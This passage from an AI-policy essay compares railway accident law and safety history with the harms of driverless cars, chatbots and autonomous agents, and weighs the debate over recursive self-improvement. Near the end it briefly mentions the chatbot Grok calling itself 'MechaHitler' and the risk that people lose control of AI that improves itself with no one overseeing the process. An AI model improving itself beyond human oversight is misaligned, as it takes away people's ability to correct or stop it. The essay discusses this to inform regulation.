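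Hindsight also affects which examples people choose. Suppose societies took up ten dangerous technologies, made six of them acceptably safe and gave up on the other four. Someone who looked only at the six still in daily use might conclude that dangerous technologies always become safe. Railways are still in daily use, but asbestos insulation and lead paint are not, because governments restricted them instead of waiting for people to adapt.

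### Lessons from the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons and gives several examples of how such comparisons can mislead.

A borrowed term can carry a false assumption. The scholars in the review tend to reject the common term "AI arms race" for the competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a specific weapon.

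A policy may also depend on something that the new case lacks. Inspectors can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make. Some proposals treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent for AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, object that the core techniques are well known and that rival states can match the best systems within months. The comparison has some force because chips are also physical objects, but a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

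People can also draw different lessons from the same events. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed, with what Katja Grace found was limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord concluded from later Soviet spying on the bomb project that an AI developer could not count on a long lead over its rivals, and so should not put off safety work. Two other scholars thought secrecy damaged the trust that countries needed to cooperate.

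Hatz still defends the nuclear comparison, arguing that it gives people concepts to think with, warns them about policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The review's selection rules favour this conclusion, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and a scholar who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would probably have made none. But Hatz also argues that it is useful to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, which is hard to dispute. Similarly, a railway finding is worth carrying over when its cause is also present in the AI case, and when the cause is missing, the difference may still teach us something about AI.

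### Gifford's four factors

Gifford's *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (2018) offers a more systematic way to reason from railways to AI. Gifford argues that new technology changes accident law through four factors: how often it injures people, how badly, how hard it is to prove a claim, and how useful society thinks the technology is. Together these push the law towards negligence, strict liability, or a no-fault scheme that pays limited sums, like workers' compensation.

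More frequent and more severe injuries can push the law toward victims or toward companies, because they create pressure to pay victims but also increase what companies might owe. If fault is hard to prove, that is a reason to drop the requirement to prove it. An industry's social usefulness is a reason to protect it, by keeping that requirement or by limiting payments.

Suppose that a technology injures 10,000 people a year and each loses $5,000.

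1. Under negligence, only one victim in ten can prove a claim. The industry pays 1,000 people in full, or $5 million.
2. Under strict liability, all 10,000 recover in full, and the industry pays $50 million.
3. Under a no-fault scheme that covers half of each loss, the industry pays $25 million.

An industry will oppose a no-fault scheme if it expects negligence law to stay in place, but may ask for one if it fears strict liability. Gifford uses this fear to explain why many American employers supported workers' compensation. They expected the fellow-servant rule to collapse and did not want juries to set damages.

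The size of each claim matters too. If proving fault costs $20,000, it is worth doing for a $500,000 injury but not for a $5,000 one. Gifford therefore expects strict liability where claims are large, and a no-fault scheme where they are small compared with the cost of proving them.

Locomotive injuries became more frequent and more severe in the mid-nineteenth century, and claims became harder to prove. These changes alone might have led judges to make it easier for victims to recover damages, but Gifford thinks the railways' usefulness outweighed them. Americans were enthusiastic about railways, and judges adopted negligence, with its three defences, because the older rule of strict liability would have discouraged investment. Meanwhile, claims became easier to bring. From 1848, states began to let the parties to a lawsuit testify, and 31 had done so by the 1880s. Lawyers began working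 for a share of the winnings, and some paid "runners" to reach accident scenes first.

This account assumes that strict liability came before the railways, which Kaczorowski disputes. Its four factors can also be fitted to almost any outcome afterwards, because frequency and severity can push either way. The clearest difficulty is the railwaymen, who around 1910 resembled factory hands in all four respects. Most factory hands got no-fault compensation, while interstate railwaymen kept the right to sue for negligence, with the fellow-servant rule gone and the other two defences only weakened. What their unions and employers wanted explains this difference better than the technology does. Gifford accepts that weighing the factors is a political choice, so they are more useful as a list of things to consider than as a way to predict outcomes.

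### From locomotives to driverless cars, chatbots and agents

Gifford applied the factors to driverless cars, which he expected to be widely available to consumers by 2021. He predicted far fewer accidents but worse injuries in those that remained, because the cars would travel faster and closer together. So far, the remaining crashes have been milder. By Waymo's figures, about 2 per cent of its cars' injury crashes caused a serious injury or death, against about 6 per cent for human drivers. The 2 per cent figure rests on only three crashes, and the analysis leaves out freeways, so Gifford could still be right about fast traffic.

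He also expected proof to be difficult, since a victim might have to separate the roles of two cars' software, the road equipment that guided them and a driver who took over at the wrong moment. He therefore proposed that car makers and the builders of road systems pay into a common fund or share strict liability. But with a fleet like Waymo's, the same company designs the driving system and runs the service, so a victim knows whom to sue. This weakens the case for a common fund, which could also make careful companies pay for careless ones. Gifford warns that a limit on damages would reduce the incentive to take care, and that lawyers who earn their living from car accident claims would fight any no-fault law.

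Gifford's article does not cover chatbots. Nobody knows how often they injure people, and the known losses range from the price of an air fare to a death. Proof is extremely hard, which by his reasoning favours a no-fault scheme. But workers' compensation could do without proof of cause because it was usually clear whether someone had been hurt at work. There is no similarly clear way to tell a crisis that a chatbot caused from one that would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, where the chatbot caused 500 of 1,500 crises, a fund that paid everyone would spend two-thirds of its money on crises the chatbot did not cause. Requiring proof of a defect, with small fixed payments when a company breaks a specific rule, seems more workable. California's companion chatbot law already provides such payments.

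Autonomous agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as buying goods or running code, without a person approving each one. One company may train the model, another build the product and a third put it to work, and the agent may deal with other companies' agents. Victims could therefore struggle to tell which company harmed them, a problem Gifford expected with driverless cars. When victims cannot tell which of several wrongdoers hurt them, some American courts make each defendant prove that it was not responsible. Gifford suggests this rule for driverless cars, and it would suit agents too. Negligence fits agents badly because it depends on what a careful company would have foreseen, and an agent may act in ways that nobody anticipated.

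| Factor | Locomotives | Driverless cars | Chatbots | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of injury | Rising | Lower than for human drivers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Severity | Much worse than with horses and hand tools | Milder so far | From small sums to deaths | From small sums to mass data theft |
| Difficulty of proof | High, especially for workers | Moderate for a fleet with one operator | Very high | High, with several companies involved |
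| Social usefulness | Very high in public opinion | High | High but disputed | High but disputed |
| Rule the factors favour | Negligence, then compensation for most workers | Strict or no-fault liability | Proof of a defect, plus fixed sums for breaking rules | Strict liability, shared if the cause is unclear |

### Railways and AI, feature by feature

Gifford's factors concern the law, but railway safety also depended on who the victims were and how much a remedy cost the company. The table compares seven features that affected how soon the railways became safer, or who bore the harm in the meantime.

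| Feature | Railways | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can trace the cause | Yes for wrecks and crushed hands, no for railway spine | Yes for driverless cars, rarely for chatbots or scoring software | Partly |
| Victims have a contract with the company | It helped passengers and hurt workers | Users accept caps on payment, and bystanders have no contract | Yes, with users closer to the workers' position |
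| Victims are organised | Trainmen were, trespassers were not | Mostly through lawyers and state officials | Partly |
| A cheap remedy also pays | Yes for air brakes, only later for couplers | Yes for safer driving, doubtful for less flattering chatbots | Partly |
| Accidents are small and frequent | Yes | Yes for everyday harms, no for disasters | Not for the largest risks |
| Use spreads slowly | Yes, as companies laid track | No for access, yes for changes in how people work | Mostly no |
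| Harm stays local | Almost always | Yes for car crashes, no for flaws in widely used software | Mostly no |

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that social media turned out worse than transport partly because its harms are harder to trace to the product. When a car or an aircraft fails, people can usually see that the product was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Transport has also had more than a century to develop standards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so they want governments to collect evidence before the harm is obvious.

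Railway history suggests that knowing the cause of an injury is not enough to get the victim compensated. Everyone knew what had crushed a brakeman's hand, but the company still rarely paid. Customers did not see the injury, and the courts excused the company. Railway spine is a closer precedent for harm from chatbots, because doctors could see no wound and disagreed about the cause.

Contracts helped passengers but hurt trainmen, and AI companies' terms treat users more like trainmen. The railway precedent is more favourable to data labellers, at least in theory. Shaw's reasoning about separate companies would make a labeller who works for an outsourcing company a stranger to the AI developer, but the labeller would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed outside workers a duty of care.

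The trainmen's brotherhoods wanted safer equipment for every member, including men who would never have a claim. People hurt by AI have little in common except the product, and graduates whom nobody hired may not know they belong to any group. Unlike early railway victims, though, they have an established profession of injury lawyers who work for a share of the award. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI about two years after ChatGPT's release. But these lawyers look for large claims, and a settlement may leave the product unchanged.

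Whether a company benefits from making its product safer depends on the product. A driverless car that crashes less is cheaper to run and easier to sell, much as air brakes allowed longer and faster trains. A chatbot that contradicts its users may be safer for someone who is deluded but less attractive to everyone else. If so, it resembles the early coupler, because a company that acts alone bears the expense and loses customers to its competitors. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

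Couplers killed hundreds of men a year in much the same way, so a change in the death rate soon became visible. A change in the risk of a disaster would not show up so quickly. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 98 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without one. If the risk is twenty times higher, at 1 in 50 a year, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years is still 67 per cent. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence about which figure was right.

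People most often exaggerate the difference between railways and AI when they compare speed. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish deployment, which makes a system available, from diffusion, which changes what people do with it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day. The distinction matters for jobs and productivity, which depend on companies reorganising their work. It matters much less for harm to a lonely teenager, who needs only a phone, or for crime, because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt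 anything.

Whether harm stays local affects politics as well as safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, since an accident at a power station would hurt the country that ran it. They expect the same pressure to discourage countries from racing to deploy AI carelessly. This is plausible for AI in hospitals and cars, but less plausible for a model that people use in a hundred countries, or for an attack on another country's computers. A bad switch at Newton, Massachusetts, could wreck only the trains that passed over it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that a flaw in a widely shared model could affect everything built on it, as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

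### The objection that AI breaks every precedent

Some forecasters think all these comparisons miss the main difference, which is that AI could design its own successors, as locomotives never did. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario of extremely fast AI progress, *AI 2027*, makes this case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. As of 2025, the group expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

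The group also thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It expects AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most, and none of these has to wait for the rest of the economy. It thinks companies are less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, after an update, called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its developer briefly took it offline, and millions of people went on using it. Finally, the group thinks people may get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all", which would rule out learning from a series of smaller accidents.

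The two sides also disagree about how fast a machine can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that driverless cars took over two decades to develop, because mistakes can do too much harm for developers to allow many of them. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive isn't inherently that slow, and future AI might also learn from fewer examples. One reader of the post objected that teenagers may start with evolved abilities that engineers cannot simply copy. That would explain why the cars were slow to learn, but it doesn't show that later systems must be equally slow.

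Arguments from history can mislead. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. One group extrapolated its growth, and the other trusted the past, in which most alarming outbreaks had faded. Trusting the past usually works better, but it did badly that time. The AI Futures Project uses the example to argue that people should not treat an uncertain danger as no danger. It also mentions the false alarm over Halley's comet in 1910.

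In their September 2025 reply, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's benefits and harms come once people put it to use, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system, so better design cannot remove them. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement happened.

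The newest evidence shows faster progress, but not yet a self-sustaining loop. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio 2026) describes a November report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. With substantial uncertainty, it attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. On those figures, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

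Whether the pace keeps doubling matters more than the first doubling. If it stays at twice the old rate, five years will bring ten years' worth of progress. If it doubles again every year, to 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old rate, the same five years will bring 62 years' worth. The AI Futures Project expects something like the second path. In a later note, Narayanan argues against inferring such acceleration from the share of tasks that AI performs. Many software teams now let AI write almost all their code, he says, yet they still need people and have sped up only moderately. He expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. But he also thinks people could lose control through full self-improvement with nobody overseeing the process, and he calls it a better target for regulation than limits on computing power.

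The railways remain a reasonable guide to how institutions respond if Narayanan is right, but they are too reassuring a guide if the AI Futures Project is right. A link-and-pin coupler crushed hands in 1900 the same way it had in 1887, so a slow law could still address the right danger. If AI progress doubled in pace, a rule that took two years to write would apply to systems that were four years ahead, at the old pace, of the ones its drafters had studied. The railway evidence about payment holds in either case, because a company that does not pay for the harm has less reason to prevent it, however capable its product is.

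### Four predictions

The predictions here are based on parts of the railway record whose causes also seem to be present in AI, though any of these predictions could be wrong.

**By the end of 2029, driverless taxis in the United States will have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers on similar roads.** Railways fitted better brakes and couplers to passenger trains long before freight trains, because passenger wrecks were conspicuous and expensive. Robotaxi crashes are also conspicuous and expensive. Human drivers would have about 22 fatal crashes in a billion miles. The prediction fails if independent researchers study at least a billion driverless miles and find a fatal crash rate at least as high as that of human drivers. Waymo's repeated trouble with closed freeway lanes is the best reason to doubt the prediction.

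**By the end of 2028, no chatbot company will have voluntarily released data that let outside researchers compare deaths or hospital admissions among users of different versions of a model.** British railway companies left most workers' accidents out of their returns until Parliament required them to include them, and American railway officials withheld facts that might hurt them in court. Waymo volunteers its mileage, which makes the company look good, so a chatbot company that expected a favourable result might release its data too.

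**By the end of 2030, no national government will publish a yearly rate of illness for data labellers and content moderators that includes contractors' staff.** British officials counted the people building new railway lines but published no separate death rate for them, and contracting made it less clear who was responsible. This forecast would be wrong if a labour ministry, in Kenya or anywhere else, published such a rate. The moderators' lawsuits make that more likely.

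**If Congress legislates on harm from AI before the end of 2030, it will require testing, reporting or safeguards before it makes it easier for injured people to sue.** Congress required couplers and brakes on freight trains in 1893 but did not pass a lasting liability law for railwaymen until 1908. This is the least certain of the four predictions, because Britain compensated injured railway workers in 1897, before it regulated their dangerous work in 1900. If the AI LEAD Act became law before any federal safety requirement, the prediction would be wrong.
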